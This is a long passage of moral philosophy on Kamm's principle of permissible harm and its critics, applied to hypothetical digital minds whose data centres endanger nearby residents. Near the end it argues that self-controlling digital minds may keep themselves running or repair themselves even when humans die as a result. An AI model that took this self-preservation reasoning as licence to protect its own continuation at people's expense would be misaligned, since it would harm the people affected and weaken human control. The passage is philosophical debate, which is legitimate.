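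Copying makes the exception harder to limit. An operator with enough power for one mind could start a thousand, and 999 of them would soon be in danger. If each could claim a share of other people's surplus, the operator could claim a whole town's surplus by making enough copies. The copies did not choose to exist, so it would be unfair to hold the operator's decision against them. But the operator put them in danger, and should have to use up its own resources before anyone takes a neighbour's.

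### Four things an operator might take

We can compare the views by imagining that the operator needs a fixed amount of power and could get it from one resident in four ways. It could sell one of her kidneys to buy the power, take the power she has stored for the winter, buy the power with her surplus savings, or divert her share of an unowned river that drives a turbine.

| What the operator takes | What she loses | Is she used, if only bodies count? | Is she used, if property counts too? |
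|---|---|---|---|
| A kidney | An organ and some of her health | Yes | Yes |
| A winter's stored power | Her life | No | Yes |
| Surplus savings | Some comforts and security | No | Yes, unless she had a duty to give them up |
| A share of an unowned river | It depends on what else she has | No | Only if she has a rightful claim to the share |

If only taking part of a person's body counts as using her as a means, a resident's kidney has more protection than her stored power, although she needs the power to survive the winter and would gladly give up a kidney to keep it. If taking property counts too, the power gains protection, but her savings seem to get as much as her kidney. That is hard to believe, even for someone who would rather lose the kidney than the money. A view on which rights vary in strength fits these cases better. It gives the stored power at least as much protection as the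 kidney, and the savings less than either. On this view, Seizure is about as hard to justify as Scan, mainly because the residents cannot live without what the operator takes.

The operator would still wrong the resident by taking her savings, but a legislature might permissibly tax them for the same purpose. The legislature would have to be careful about which savings it counted as surplus. Wheeler points out that people keep reserves partly as insurance, which is why someone with only one kidney has more reason to avoid dangerous sports. If digital minds were pushing up the price of energy, the resident might need savings that looked excessive this year to heat her home next winter.

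The river is the hardest of the four because nobody owns it. Wheeler accepts John Locke's condition that anyone who takes something unowned must leave "enough and as good" for others. If the operator took some of the flow and left the resident as much as she could use, she would have no complaint. If there were too little for everyone, what each could claim would depend on who counted as a claimant, and an equal share might become very small as digital minds multiplied. Driftwood suggests that it can be permissible to reach a scarce, unowned thing first. But a resident who has heated her home from the river for years is more like Albert once he is holding the wood. Pulling him off it so that someone else could float would be much harder to defend than reaching it before him.

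## When may a greater good cause a lesser harm?

Neither the doctrine of double effect nor the means principle explains why the doctor in Foot's gas case acts wrongly. The doctor neither intends the bystander's death nor uses the bystander as a means, but the same is true of the driver in Trolley and the man on the side track. Kamm thinks philosophers have concentrated on the difference between turning a trolley and toppling a man in front of it, and neglected the difference between the trolley case and the gas case. She designed her principle of permissible harm to explain both differences. She began working on the problem in the 1980s, developed the principle at length in *Intricate Ethics* (2007), and summarised it in her 2013 lectures.

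### Four ways to save five people

In Lazy Susan, nobody can turn the trolley, but the five are sitting on a huge swivel table, and a bystander can rotate it to move them out of the trolley's path. When they reach the safe area, their weight sets off a rockslide that kills someone else. Kamm thinks the bystander may rotate the table. The five are already out of the trolley's path when the rocks start to fall, so the harm is caused by the good the bystander wanted to achieve.

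Lazy Susan counts against the simple explanation of Trolley that the driver may turn because he only moves an existing danger from five people to one. The rocks there were never a danger to the five. If rotating the table is permissible for the same reason as turning the trolley, that reason can't be that the same threat is moved from one group to another.

In Trolley, the harm doesn't come from the five being safe in quite this way. The trolley kills the man, and turning it is a means of saving the five. But Kamm argues that if nothing else threatens the five, the trolley's moving away is the same thing as their becoming free of it, not a cause of it, much as one guest's leaving a party is the same thing as the party having one guest fewer. She calls the five's safety the "noncausal flip side" of the trolley's movement. The driver's steering has no such flip side, because it causes the trolley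 to move, but the steering doesn't hit the man.

Strictly, the flip side of turning the trolley is only the first instant of the five people's safety. Giving five people one more instant of life would not justify killing a man. The years they can expect to live afterwards justify turning the trolley, and Kamm says that the first instant is part of those years as well as one of their causes.

Kamm thinks a bystander may not act in the Two Trolleys case. One trolley is heading toward five people, and a second is on a track where it will hurt nobody. The bystander can switch the second trolley so that it knocks the first away from the five, but it will run over someone on the way. Judith Thomson suggested that people approve of turning a trolley because it doesn't look like a drastic assault on anyone. If so, they should also approve in Two Trolleys, since the bystander again only turns a trolley.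 Kamm doubts that they would. The second trolley never threatened the five, so its movement is not part of their being safe. It only causes the first trolley to move away, which makes it what Kamm calls a mere means. The gas in Foot's example is also a mere means, as is a bomb that stops a trolley but kills a person nearby.

Kamm thinks it is sometimes permissible to use a mere means that causes a death. Suppose the gas the doctor needs is harmless, but spraying it changes the air currents, which carry deadly germs from a sealed corner to one person. She thinks the doctor may use the gas, even knowing that this will happen. She is more tentative about a version of Two Trolleys in which the second trolley hits nobody but shakes loose rocks that kill someone.

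The difference is that Foot's gas kills the bystander directly, whereas the harmless gas kills indirectly, by disturbing something that was there anyway. Whether something kills directly in Kamm's sense does not depend on the number of steps. If an agent brought in a very complicated machine to save the five and it ended up crushing someone, it would still kill directly.

Her rough statement of the principle covers serious harm to innocent people who threaten nobody, where the agent saves others and the good is greater than the harm. It has four parts:

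- An act is permissible if the greater good, or a component of it, leads to the lesser harm, even directly (Lazy Susan).
- An act is permissible if the harm comes from a means that has the greater good, or a component of it, as its noncausal flip side (Trolley).
- An act is impermissible if a mere means to the good causes the harm directly (Two Trolleys and Foot's gas).
- An act is impermissible if a mere means causes a harm that is itself a mere means to the good (toppling a man into the trolley's path).

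Kamm calls this a "downstreamish" principle because the harm usually has to be causally downstream of the good. The "-ish" allows for cases such as Loop, where the harm also helps to preserve the good.

She adds that a more exact version would consider whether a harm is required for the good, not only whether it contributes. Suppose a trolley turned away from five people would roll over a switch that saves them from a second danger, but it hits a man first and his body lands on the switch instead. His death contributes to saving them but isn't required, because the trolley would have pressed the switch if he hadn't been there.

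Kamm (2016) says in *The Trolley Problem and Aggression* that the principle also need not apply to people with special immunity. For example, a country at war may not divert a missile from a hundred of its own civilians to a neutral country, even if only twenty people would die there. The principle doesn't require victims to submit, either. Kamm thinks the man on the side track may send the trolley back, even if it then kills the five or the person who turned it, whereas Tadros thought the man may not stop the driver from turning it. In Kamm's view, the person who turned the trolley was justified in infringing the man's right, but the man still had that right.

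### Forbidden side effects

Kamm's principle judges harms by how they are caused, whereas the doctrine of double effect judges them by what the agent intends, so her principle forbids some harms that nobody intends. The bystander in Two Trolleys might hope that the person on the track will jump clear, since the plan would work just as well. Double effect could allow the plan because five lives are at stake, but Kamm's principle forbids it because the person is killed by a mere means to saving the five. Her principle also forbids more than the means principle does, since nobody in Two Trolleys or Foot's gas case uses the victim. But it is more lenient than double effect in Bad Man Trolley, where it allows the hateful driver to turn the trolley.

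Kamm also uses the principle to reply to Foot and Thomson, who thought it mattered whether the agent would otherwise kill the five or only let them die. She imagines a driver who can run down the five, turn the trolley so that it topples two people from a bridge, or press a switch that topples one man from the bridge into the trolley's path. Kamm thinks the driver might be permitted to kill the two but not the one, even though toppling the one would kill the fewest people, because the two would die as a result of the five being freed from the trolley, while the one would die as a means of freeing them. She suggests that permissibility depends mainly on relations like these between the people who die and the people who live. These relations are the same whether the driver or a passer-by acts, so a passer-by could have the same permission as the driver, even if only the driver has a duty to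 act on it.

### Substitution and subordination

Kamm tentatively offers a reason for this intricate principle. She suggests that permissible harm *substitutes* some people for others, while impermissible harm *subordinates* some people to others. In Trolley, the man takes the place of the five in being hit. A man toppled from a bridge is instead made to serve the people his body protects, which could reasonably be called subordination.

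It is harder to see how the victims of a bomb or a gas are subordinated, since nobody uses them. Kamm answers that we would ordinarily leave a bomb alone if setting it off would kill someone. If we set it off because it will turn the trolley away from the five, we let a bomb outweigh a person's life. In her words, the five "transmit their value" to the bomb, and she thinks this is wrong. The victim's life then competes with a device that is useful to the five, whereas in Trolley the man's life competes with the five lives themselves.

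Kamm reaches a similar conclusion about a trolley heading towards eight people. We can turn it either towards one person or onto an empty road, where it will block our only route to five others who need rescuing from a different danger. She thinks we should block the road and let the five die. Killing the one person to keep the road clear would treat the road as if it were as important as the five people we could reach by it.

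In *Off Her Trolley?*, Norcross (2008) argues that this idea is confused. In another of Kamm's cases, a trolley is about to destroy a tool that could save many lives, and we could turn the trolley only by killing one person. Kamm says that we may not turn it, because the many would be transmitting their importance to the tool. Norcross replies that the one person transmits importance too, and that the many just transmit more. If the side track were empty, we would save the tool even if it could provide only a little enjoyment, so the person's presence there already lowers what the tool is worth to us. He also points out that we may kill the man in Trolley only because doing so achieves a good for the five, so the man's position depends on their good as well.

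Norcross's second point does not remove the difference between someone whose death helps the five and someone whose death doesn't. But his first point is damaging where the victim is not used. A gas that cures five people matters only because of their lives, and everyone who reaches for a useful object gives it importance in this way. Saying that the five wrongly lend their value to the gas seems to restate the judgement that we may not use it. In *Responses to Commentators on Intricate Ethics*, Kamm (2008) expresses some sympathy with the complaint of another commentator, Henry Richardson, that she had stretched subordination to cover too much, as in the case of the tool.

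### Kamm's own counterexamples

Kamm herself found problems with the principle. In the original Tractor Case, a trolley and a deadly tractor are heading towards five people. If we turn the trolley, it will gently push a man into the tractor's path, and his body will stop the tractor. She thinks we may not turn the trolley, because the tractor would still threaten the five, and the man's death is what would remove that threat.

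In Tractor Case II, the trolley presses a switch as it turns, and the switch stops the tractor. The trolley also kills a man on the side track, but his death does nothing to stop the tractor. Turning the trolley now seems permissible. But its moving away still doesn't in itself constitute the five being safe, because the tractor will kill them unless the switch stops it. The trolley *causes* their rescue and directly kills the man, so the principle as stated doesn't permit turning it.

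Kamm credits the philosopher Thomas Hurka with stressing that the principle ties the removal of a threat too closely to the greater good. Real rescues often involve several dangers, and removing one rarely makes anyone safe. She instead asks whether the person dies from the removal of *something* that stood in the way of the good. Turning the trolley in Tractor Case II removes one obstacle to saving the five, even though another remains. The second trolley in Two Trolleys was never an obstacle, so it is still a mere means.

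Kamm's other counterexample suggests that the principle permits too much. A trolley is heading towards eight people. A bystander can turn it towards one person, or towards a life-support machine that he owns and is voluntarily using to keep five other people alive. If he turns it towards the machine, the five will die. Turning it towards the one person would leave four more people alive, and the death would come about in the same way as in Trolley. But Kamm thinks he should turn it towards the machine.

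She has to explain why five lives outweigh one in Trolley but not here. Her answer is that the five on the track have a complaint if the trolley hits them, whereas people on a machine have no complaint if its owner stops providing help he never owed them. The one person on the side track does have a complaint. She can't explain the difference by a duty to help the five, because she thinks a passer-by has no duty to turn the trolley. She concludes that the greater good must be "a state whose not coming about someone would have a complaint against". This condition could be hard to meet for minds that nobody has yet created.

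Kamm uses "complaint" broadly. If the wind were blowing the trolley towards the five, nobody would be treating them unjustly, but she thinks a passer-by might still be allowed to turn it. So she says that people can have a complaint simply because what is happening to them is not rightful treatment. This makes the condition hard to apply. The life-support case shows that some losses don't count in the same way as others, but the word "complaint" gives little help in identifying those losses outside cases in which someone withdraws optional help.

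Who owns the machine also matters. The five have no complaint if the owner disconnects them, but they might if a stranger did. Kamm argues that who acts is usually less important than how they act, but accepts that it sometimes matters because it can affect whether people have a complaint.

### What if the good itself does the killing?

Kamm has since revisited the cases that first suggested the principle to her. In one, a harmless gas cures five patients, and when they begin to breathe normally, they stir up germs that kill someone else. She had taken this as evidence that a greater good may permissibly cause a lesser harm. But the case may seem acceptable because the doctor did not introduce the germs, which were already in the room, rather than because the greater good causes the harm.

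She therefore proposes a cleaner test, Cramped Quarters. Six people are packed into a tiny space, and five are ill. If the five recover, their chests will expand as they breathe and press on the sixth person's chest until he suffocates. Here the good causes the harm without an intermediary. Kamm doesn't say whether curing the five is permissible. If it isn't, a greater good may cause a lesser harm only by way of something already in the environment, such as germs or rocks. But she also thinks a mere means may cause harm in that way, as the harmless gas does. There might then be no moral difference between harm caused by a good and harm caused by a mere means, and she suggests that an "Independent Intermediary Principle" might have to replace the old one.

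The harm in Trolley would still be permissible after the change, since the trolley was also there before anyone acted. The harm in Heat is less likely to remain permissible, because the minds' own computation gives off the heat that kills.

Kamm also doubts that the good has to be greater than the harm. Suppose the trolley is heading towards one man, who can protect himself with a shield, though the trolley will bounce off it and kill five people. She thinks he may use the shield, and that he may jump to safe ground even if this starts a rockslide that kills five. But he may not stop the trolley by toppling five people in front of it, or with a bomb that kills five. None of these acts produces a greater good, yet how he causes the deaths still seems to matter. She infers that the principle has two separable parts, one about how a harm comes about and one about whether the good is greater.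 Both apply to an impartial agent. The threatened man may favour himself, and perhaps a friend or bodyguard may act for him, but the first part still limits how any of them may kill.

### Bomb fragments and factory fragments

Hurka's main objection, in a comment published with Kamm's lectures, is to what the principle implies about bombing an arms factory. Suppose the bombing will do enough good to justify some civilian deaths. Hurka argues that, under the principle, it is impermissible if pieces of the bomb kill the civilians but can be permissible if pieces of the factory kill them. This is because the bomb is a mere means, while the factory's flying apart is the destruction that the pilot needs to bring about.

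It is very hard to believe that this distinction matters. A commander who followed the principle might have to reject a bomb whose casing would kill one person and choose another that would kill three with flying bricks. The civilians and their families would have no reason to want the commander to draw this distinction.

Kamm's later thoughts don't remove the problem. If what matters is whether the harm comes through something already in the environment, the new principle would separate the two bombings just as the old one does, because the bricks were there before the attack and the bomb was not. A defender of Kamm could say that the pilot is more closely responsible for what his own weapon does than for what it disturbs. That might justify a small difference between the two deaths, but it is much less plausible as the line between permissible and impermissible killing.

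Hurka also argues that the principle lacks a good rationale, because it draws an arbitrary line within a sequence of means and uses "the greater good" ambiguously. In the bomb version of Trolley, for instance, the explosion moves the trolley away, which frees the five, which lets them live for many more years. If the greater good is their being free of the trolley at that moment, then the trolley's moving away constitutes it, but being free at that moment is not good enough to justify a death. If the greater good is the years of life, the trolley's moving away seems to be just another cause of it.

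The best reply available is Kamm's point about the first instant, which she first made in response to Derek Parfit. The instant in which the five become safe is part of the life that justifies saving them, so a harm that follows from that instant follows from part of the greater good. This removes the ambiguity, at least in simple cases. But that instant is only a tiny part of what the five gain, and it is not obvious why a harm that follows from it should be so much easier to justify than a harm that comes a moment earlier.

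### Can we trust judgements about cases?

Norcross objects both to Kamm's principle and to how she arrives at it. In a passage he quotes, she advises philosophers to consider as many of their own judgements about cases as they need, not to dismiss any merely because it conflicts with a simple principle, and to be ready for a surprising result. She thinks this accomplishes more than surveying everyone. Norcross replies that he has tried many of her cases on students, colleagues, friends and family, and for some of the crucial ones found nobody who agreed with her.

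In one trolley case, we have already turned the trolley away from five people and towards three. We can now turn it again, towards one person whom it could not have reached at the start. According to Norcross, Kamm thinks we may not do this. Everyone Norcross asked, including committed nonconsequentialists, thought we obviously may.

He also reports that judgements change with the order in which a teacher presents the cases. When he describes Trolley before Transplant, more than 95% of his students approve of turning the trolley and about 85% reject taking the organs. When he reverses the order, even more reject taking the organs and many fewer approve of turning the trolley.

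A case by the philosopher Peter Unger produces a larger effect. A trolley is heading towards six people. We can do nothing, turn it towards three others, stop it with a second trolley, killing the two people on board, or steer a large man on motorised roller skates into its path. Norcross gave a random half of each class all four options, and between 75% and 85% said using the large man was at least permissible. The other half could choose only between using the large man and doing nothing. In all but one of these groups, between 65% and 75% said only doing nothing was permissible. Yet everyone in both halves said the two middle options made no moral difference.

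These were informal classroom polls, and Norcross gives ranges instead of counts. Kamm (1998), in *Grouping and the Imposition of Loss*, had already critically examined Unger's use of cases with several options. Kamm argues in her lectures that an extra option can change what is permissible even if nobody takes it, for example by forcing an agent to choose between himself and someone else. But Norcross's students denied that the extra options mattered, so they can't all have been right about both the cases and the options. Kamm also says that fitting a principle to judgements is only the first stage, and that the next is to see whether the principle reflects something morally significant. If the judgements are as unstable as Norcross found, her account depends heavily on substitution and subordination to meet that second test.

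Some of Norcross's cases are less troubling for her. In one, an unstoppable machine will take one person's organs and transplant them into five patients, and he asks why removing the organs couldn't count as the flip side of the patients' being cured. But even though the cure is guaranteed to follow the removal, the two are different events, because the patients still have failing organs while the machine carries the new ones across the room.

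In another case, a large man is about to cross the track, and speeding up the trolley would make it hit him and stop before reaching the five. Norcross suggests that speeding it up frees the five from the problem of being hit at the old speed, so Kamm should allow it. Kamm replies that, apart from hitting the man, the extra speed does nothing to save them. It would be different if the trolley had to go faster to jump over the five.

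Norcross then adds a detail to the Tractor Case: the trolley cuts off the head of the man on the side track, and the head rolls downhill and stops the tractor. He finds it absurd that we could permissibly turn a trolley that will behead someone, but not if a tractor is also coming and the head will stop it. But without the tractor, turning the trolley saves five people whatever happens to the man, whereas with the tractor coming, it saves nobody unless he dies. The only justification left for killing him is then that his death will be useful, and Kamm can reasonably treat that change as morally important.

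Norcross's last example is much closer to Hurka's. A missile can divert a meteor that would kill a great many people, but only if someone presses the launch button within ten seconds of noon. One of the two scientists in the launch room has died in an accident and is slumped in front of the button, and the other is unconscious. A general outside can throw in a grenade, which will push the dead man onto the button but will also kill the survivor. If the blast itself kills him, Kamm's principle seems to forbid throwing the grenade. If the blast brings part of the roof down on him, the principle seems to allow it. And if an engineer has fitted a sensor that blocks the launch while anyone in the room is alive, the survivor's death becomes a means, and the principle again forbids throwing the grenade.

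Norcross concludes that nonconsequentialists like Kamm fetishise certain causal processes at the expense of how people fare. Kamm replies that she doesn't care how many links there are in a causal chain, and that he overlooks her distinction between a harm that a good requires and one that merely happens to produce it. Neither point resolves the sensor case, where the death is necessary. A more general answer is that she regards inviolability, meaning a person's protection against certain kinds of harm, as a status people already have rather than a good result to bring about. That explains why she doesn't simply add up how people fare, but it doesn't explain why their status should protect them from the grenade and not from the roof.

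Norcross recommends giving up the search for such constraints and accepting consequentialism. That would permit the doctor in Foot's gas case to use the gas, but it would also permit the doctor in Transplant to take the organs. Someone who rejects both acts but approves of turning the trolley could drop Kamm's distinction between bombs and bricks, but would still have to explain why the person killed by the trolley has less protection than the person killed by the gas.

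## Does Kamm's principle cover the resources digital minds consume?

A digital mind depends on mines, chip factories, power stations and cooling equipment as well as on the computation that makes it a mind, and any of these could kill people. Kamm's principle may permit a death caused by the minds' welfare itself, but not one caused directly by something that merely helps to produce that welfare. The principle might therefore allow Heat and forbid Coolant, although ten residents die as a side effect in both.

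Kamm does not discuss digital minds. The judgements below about trolleys, patients and taxes are hers. Those about data centres are applications of her principle, and she might not accept them.

### From the mine to the mind

Kamm comes closest to judging a long chain of production in her reply to the philosopher Guido Pincione. He suggested that a government might defend subsidies for the unemployed in the same way as turning a trolley, with the taxes that pay for them as a side effect. Kamm answered that a subsidy written into law benefits no one until people have the money, so the law is a mere means, like a bomb that moves the trolley away.

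By the same reasoning, copper ore, a boxed chip and the current in a cable are not yet good for any mind. If a dam at the mine bursts and drowns ten people, or smoke from the power station poisons them, a mere means has killed them directly. This is true even if the operator uses a power station that somebody else built years ago, because Kamm counts a death as direct if the thing we use kills the person, whether or not it was there before we acted.

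Computation is different if it constitutes the minds' experiences instead of causing them. The closest comparison is Lazy Susan, where Kamm describes the five people's moving as an aspect of the swivel table's moving. She also considers a version in which a bystander has to bring in the table and put it under them. The operator likewise brings in machinery, but once it is running, the minds' living could be an aspect of its running. Pressing the start button only causes this, but that doesn't matter because the button, like the switch that turns the trolley, doesn't itself kill anyone.

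Heat therefore seems to pass the original principle, and in one respect it fits the principle better than Trolley does. The trolley's moving away constitutes only the first instant of the five people's safety, and the years of life that justify killing the man come later. A computer gives off heat for as long as it runs, so every hour of heat in the settlement accompanies an hour of life for the minds.

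Digital minds might also harm people by spending money. Kamm accepts that one economic harm would satisfy her principle. In her example, a government pays subsidies out of donations, and the extra purchasing power of the poor reduces what the rich can buy, so the good itself causes the harm. Digital minds with incomes could harm humans in the same way if the electricity they bought to live on drove up its price. But if the operator drove up the price by stockpiling power before any mind was running, a mere means would cause the harm. The rich people in Kamm's example can also still buy almost as much as before, which is a much smaller harm than residents no longer being able to afford to heat their homes.

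### Coolant and the minds' breathing

Kamm's principle forbids Coolant for the same reason as Foot's gas case, since the gas is a mere means that kills directly.

The operator might reply that cooling is part of a digital mind's normal functioning, as breathing is part of a human's. Kamm counts breathing as part of the good of being alive. In one of her cases, a heavy weight is crushing five people. A single normal breath would push it off them, but it would then roll onto someone else and kill him. She thinks they may take the breath. If a computer full of minds draws in cold gas and blows out hot gas, perhaps this counts as the minds' breathing.

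This reply fails in Coolant, because the gas kills the residents before any mind is running, so it can't be part of any mind's life. The reply has more force where minds already exist and their cooling system gives off something deadly. It is then hard to say which processes are part of the minds' lives and which belong only to their equipment. In a human body this distinction is fairly clear, but a data centre's pumps, fans and batteries may serve thousands of minds at once, and there is no obvious reason to count the fans as part of the minds' lives but not the generator that drives them.

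### Does it matter where the heat comes from?

Suppose the data centre has its own power station, and the processors and the station each give off enough heat to kill the residents. The original principle may allow the operator to vent the processors' heat towards the settlement, but it forbids venting the station's heat there, because generating electricity is a mere means.

Hurka's objection to distinguishing between fragments of a bomb and fragments of a factory is at least as strong here. The heat would reach the same houses at the same temperature, and the residents would have no reason to care which building it came from. An operator choosing between two sites might have to prefer one where the processors' heat would kill three people to one where the generator's heat would kill one. The same problem arises within a single chip, where some heat comes from the switching that carries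 out the computation and some from current that leaks through the transistors whether or not they are switching. If neither would be fatal without the other, it is unclear whether the principle permits the harm.

The case for Heat also depends on a theory of mind. Norcross points out that on some widely accepted accounts of causation, turning the trolley causes the five to be saved, so Kamm needs an account that lets her deny this. To allow Heat, she would also need the view that the right kind of computation constitutes experience. Many dualists believe instead that experiences are distinct from the physical processes that cause them. If they are right, the computation looks like a mere means, and Heat is impermissible for the same reason as Coolant. Yet on both theories, there is the same amount of heat, the same people die and the minds are equally happy. It is hard to believe that an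 operator must know which theory is true to find out whether it may kill ten people.

Kamm could reply that running is part of being alive for a digital mind, even if running only causes the mind's experiences, much as the first instant of safety is both part of a longer life and a cause of it. This reply is reasonable, but it works only if being alive is part of what makes the outcome good, apart from any experience, so someone who thinks that only experiences make a life good can't use it.

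Other theories of welfare would let the operator count too much as part of the good. Shulman and Bostrom observe that a digital mind could have preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that someone press a particular red button at least once. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, pressing the button is part of the mind's welfare and not a means to it. Suppose an operator designs a million minds that want a certain valley to be a lake. Flooding the valley would then be part of their good. The principle as stated allows a greater good to cause a lesser harm directly, so the operator could permissibly flood the valley even if the water drowned the people living there. Shulman and Bostrom note that some theories exclude malevolent preferences, but wanting a lake is not malevolent. An operator could make almost any deadly process part of the good by creating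 minds that wanted it.

### Harmless machines and existing dangers

We can change Coolant so that the gas is harmless, but releasing it shifts the air currents, which draw poisonous fumes out of an abandoned mine and into the residents' homes. Kamm suspects that using a harmless gas is permissible in a similar case, where it disturbs deadly germs. The operator might then be allowed to proceed too, although it knows as surely as in the original case that ten people will die.

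Kamm's idea that people wrongly transmit their value to a deadly gas doesn't seem to distinguish using a deadly gas from using a harmless one that releases deadly fumes. An operator who uses the harmless gas, knowing that it will release the fumes, also lets the use of a gas outweigh the residents' lives.

The distinction would also excuse a great deal of industrial harm. A power station's carbon dioxide harms people far away by warming the climate and so changing the floods and heatwaves they face, rather than by poisoning them. On a natural reading of the principle, the station's smoke kills directly and its carbon dioxide kills indirectly, so an operator would need to worry much more about the smoke, even if the carbon dioxide killed more people.

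Kamm's later doubt about Cramped Quarters would change the result for Heat if it means that even a good can permissibly kill only through something already in the environment. The heat travels through air that was already there, but so does Foot's gas, which Kamm says kills directly, so air that only carries a danger to its victim does not seem to count as an intermediary. On that reading, Heat would be impermissible unless the warmth killed people by some further route, such as by loosening snow on the slope above the settlement.

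| What kills the residents | Original principle | If even a good may kill only through an intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke from the power station | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Deadly cooling gas (Coolant) | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Mine fumes that a harmless cooling gas draws out | Probably permissible | Probably permissible |
| Heat from the computation (Heat) | Permissible, if computation constitutes the good | Impermissible |
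| An avalanche that the computation's heat sets off | Permissible | Permissible |

The table depends on the assumption that the minds' welfare is the kind of good that can justify a killing, which is doubtful when the minds do not exist yet.

### Who could complain if the minds never existed?

Kamm's principle concerns harming some people to save others, and she adds that someone must have a complaint if the greater good does not come about. The operator in Heat is not saving anyone. If it never starts the computers, no mind exists to have a complaint, even in Kamm's broad sense. Kamm does not apply this condition to creation, but if we do, Heat fails it whether or not the computation constitutes the minds' experiences.

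The complaint condition is compatible with thinking that a million good new lives would make the world better, because it limits which goods can override a person's objection to being killed, and some real goods can't. In the life-support case, for instance, Kamm does not think that four extra survivors justify killing one person. Under the condition, the operator also can't justify flooding the valley by creating minds that want a lake, because nobody could complain that the valley is dry before those minds exist.

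One could reject the condition. Kamm calls her conclusion about these cases tentative, and she reached it by thinking about someone who withdraws optional help. A narrower rule would cover only that situation and leave open whether the condition applies to creating new beings. But some further restriction seems necessary, because hardly anyone thinks a couple could justify causing a neighbour's death as a side effect of having five happy children.

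Now suppose a million minds already exist in a distant data centre that a flood is about to destroy. The operator can save them only by moving them to the site beside the settlement, where their heat will kill ten residents. These minds would have a complaint if the flood reached them. The case resembles Lazy Susan, where the five cause a rockslide by being in the safe place. The original principle permits the move if computation constitutes the minds' lives, although the later doubt about intermediaries remains. Preserving minds is therefore much easier to defend than creating them, even if the computation, the heat and the deaths are the same.

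The operator might instead be able to divert the flood towards ten people. Kamm's view that we may not kill someone to keep a rescue road open then becomes relevant. If the flood is heading for the computers the minds run on, diverting it is like turning the trolley away from five people. If it is heading for the power station that supplies those computers, diverting it protects only a means of keeping the minds alive, so it is impermissible on her view. But the minds would die in either case, as they would if someone cut a cable halfway between the two buildings.

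### Minds that depend on their operator

It also matters who is keeping the minds alive. Suppose an operator has been running a million minds as a favour, and the weather changes so that the heat from their hardware will kill ten residents. If the operator is free to switch the minds off, Kamm's life-support case suggests that it should. A stranger who could rescue the same minds from a flood might then be permitted to cause more harm in saving them than the operator may cause by keeping them running.

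This conclusion depends on the support being optional. It is not optional if the minds have paid for their hosting or own the hardware. It may also not be optional if the operator created the minds, since someone who deliberately creates a dependent being plausibly owes it support, as a parent does.

Creators could exploit that exception. An operator might create a million minds in winter, when their heat does no damage, and announce in summer that it has to protect them. Judith Thomson imagined a doctor who has caused five patients' organ failure and could save them by killing a healthy person for his organs. She concluded that this doctor has no more right to kill than any other doctor, and Kamm agrees that endangering people does not give someone permission to kill in whatever way would save them. But this only limits how the operator may save the minds, and a way that gives off deadly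 heat might be permitted. It seems better to judge the whole plan. If the operator knew in winter what would happen in summer, it chose to create the minds knowing that ten people would die, and nobody would have had a complaint if it had decided not to create them.

Some cases fall between creation and preservation. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to encourage operators to erase old minds and immediately replace them with newer ones. Under the complaint condition, the old mind has a claim to continue but the replacement has no claim to be created, though someone who counts only total welfare might see no loss in the exchange. Shulman and Bostrom also leave open whether an exact copy of a mind is the same person or a new one. Restarting a saved file after a flood may be a rescue if the copy is the same person, but if it is a new person, restarting the file is creation, and nobody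 could have complained if the operator had not done it.

Faster hardware raises a similar question, because existing minds would benefit from it and could complain about staying slow. But a mind that continues at its usual speed is not in danger, and nobody is obviously failing to treat it rightfully. The complaint condition therefore gives the operator little reason to kill residents to speed up minds that are already safe.

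### What may the minds do for themselves?

Kamm also asks what threatened people may do to save themselves. Five people dying of organ failure may not kill someone for organs, or release a curative gas that will kill a bystander. But they may cure themselves by harmless means, even if they know that their normal breathing will then move deadly germs towards someone else. They may also hold up a shield against an oncoming weight, even if the weight will bounce off and kill someone else. Kamm says a shield differs from a dangerous gas because it harms nobody unless something strikes it.

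We can extend these judgements to a million minds that control their own equipment and discover a fault that will soon shut them down permanently. They may not scan the residents for spare parts or release the deadly gas in Coolant. They may repair the fault, even if their continued running will thaw the ground and release poisonous gas trapped in it. They may also protect themselves from a power surge by switching on a device that will deflect it into the settlement. It is less clear that they may keep running if their own heat will kill the residents, since this is again like Cramped Quarters.

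Kamm lets one threatened man jump to safety even though five other people die as a result, so a single digital mind could repair itself even if ten residents would die and it got no more out of life than a human does. The permission comes from the mind's own stake in surviving, so it does not depend on there being a million minds or on how few resources digital welfare requires. Residents have the same permission, so one of them may deflect the surge away from her house even if it then destroys a data centre full of minds. Kamm's examples of this kind involve no more than five deaths, and there may be some number beyond which even saving oneself is wrong.

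The permission does not extend to minds that nobody has created, because they are not under threat. It also does not obviously allow a mind to copy itself or run faster when doing so harms the residents, since the people in Kamm's cases would otherwise die.

### What may an impartial allocator do?

Kamm's allowance for people who act on behalf of someone they care about might cover an engineer who has befriended a digital mind. It is less clear that it covers a company that cares about the minds only because they make money.

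A public official who decides which data centres stay open has no such excuse for favouring one side. Kamm thinks an impartial bystander may shield five people from a trolley that will then hit one, but should not shield one person if the trolley will then hit five. The official may therefore have to refuse to help a single mind if doing so would kill ten residents, even though the mind could permissibly help itself in the same way. She may do more for a million threatened minds, but she still may not use the gas in Coolant.

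Impartiality sometimes means saving the smaller group. In another of Kamm's cases, one person is lying in front of five on the track, and his body will stop the trolley. An impartial bystander should pull him clear if she can, although the five will then die, because his usefulness to them does not justify leaving him there. If an object were blocking the trolley instead, she would not be allowed to remove it. Suppose that ten residents are trapped in a drainage tunnel and their bodies are holding floodwater back from the minds' computers. The official should get them out, which fits Ferzan's view that nobody is entitled to use a sleeping man as a shield. But Kamm also thinks that a bystander who can move either the five or the one, but not both, may move the five. Likewise, if the official has time to move only the computers or only the residents, she may move the computers.

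### Why residents may fight back

Even if the harm to the residents were permissible, it would not follow that they had to accept it. Kamm says the man on the side track may send the trolley back, both because his right is infringed and because the five would be no worse off than if nobody had turned it in the first place.

This reason applies well to minds the operator has moved out of a flood. If a resident shuts down the new site, she leaves them no worse off than if nobody had rescued them. The reason applies less well to new minds, because it is unclear how to compare losing a life with never having had one. But it would be odd if residents had less right to resist when the operator wrongly created the minds than when it justifiably rescued them. Kamm also thinks that a man may push a trolley away from himself towards five people who were never in danger, so on her view resistance can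 be permissible even if it leaves others worse off.

The two kinds of resistance also differ because the minds' own activity is killing the residents in Heat, whereas the five people in Trolley are not a danger to the man on the side track. Although the minds are innocent, they threaten the residents, and Kamm says that the limits in her principle do not necessarily apply to people who threaten others. A resident may therefore have more freedom to shut down the minds than to harm an uninvolved neighbour.

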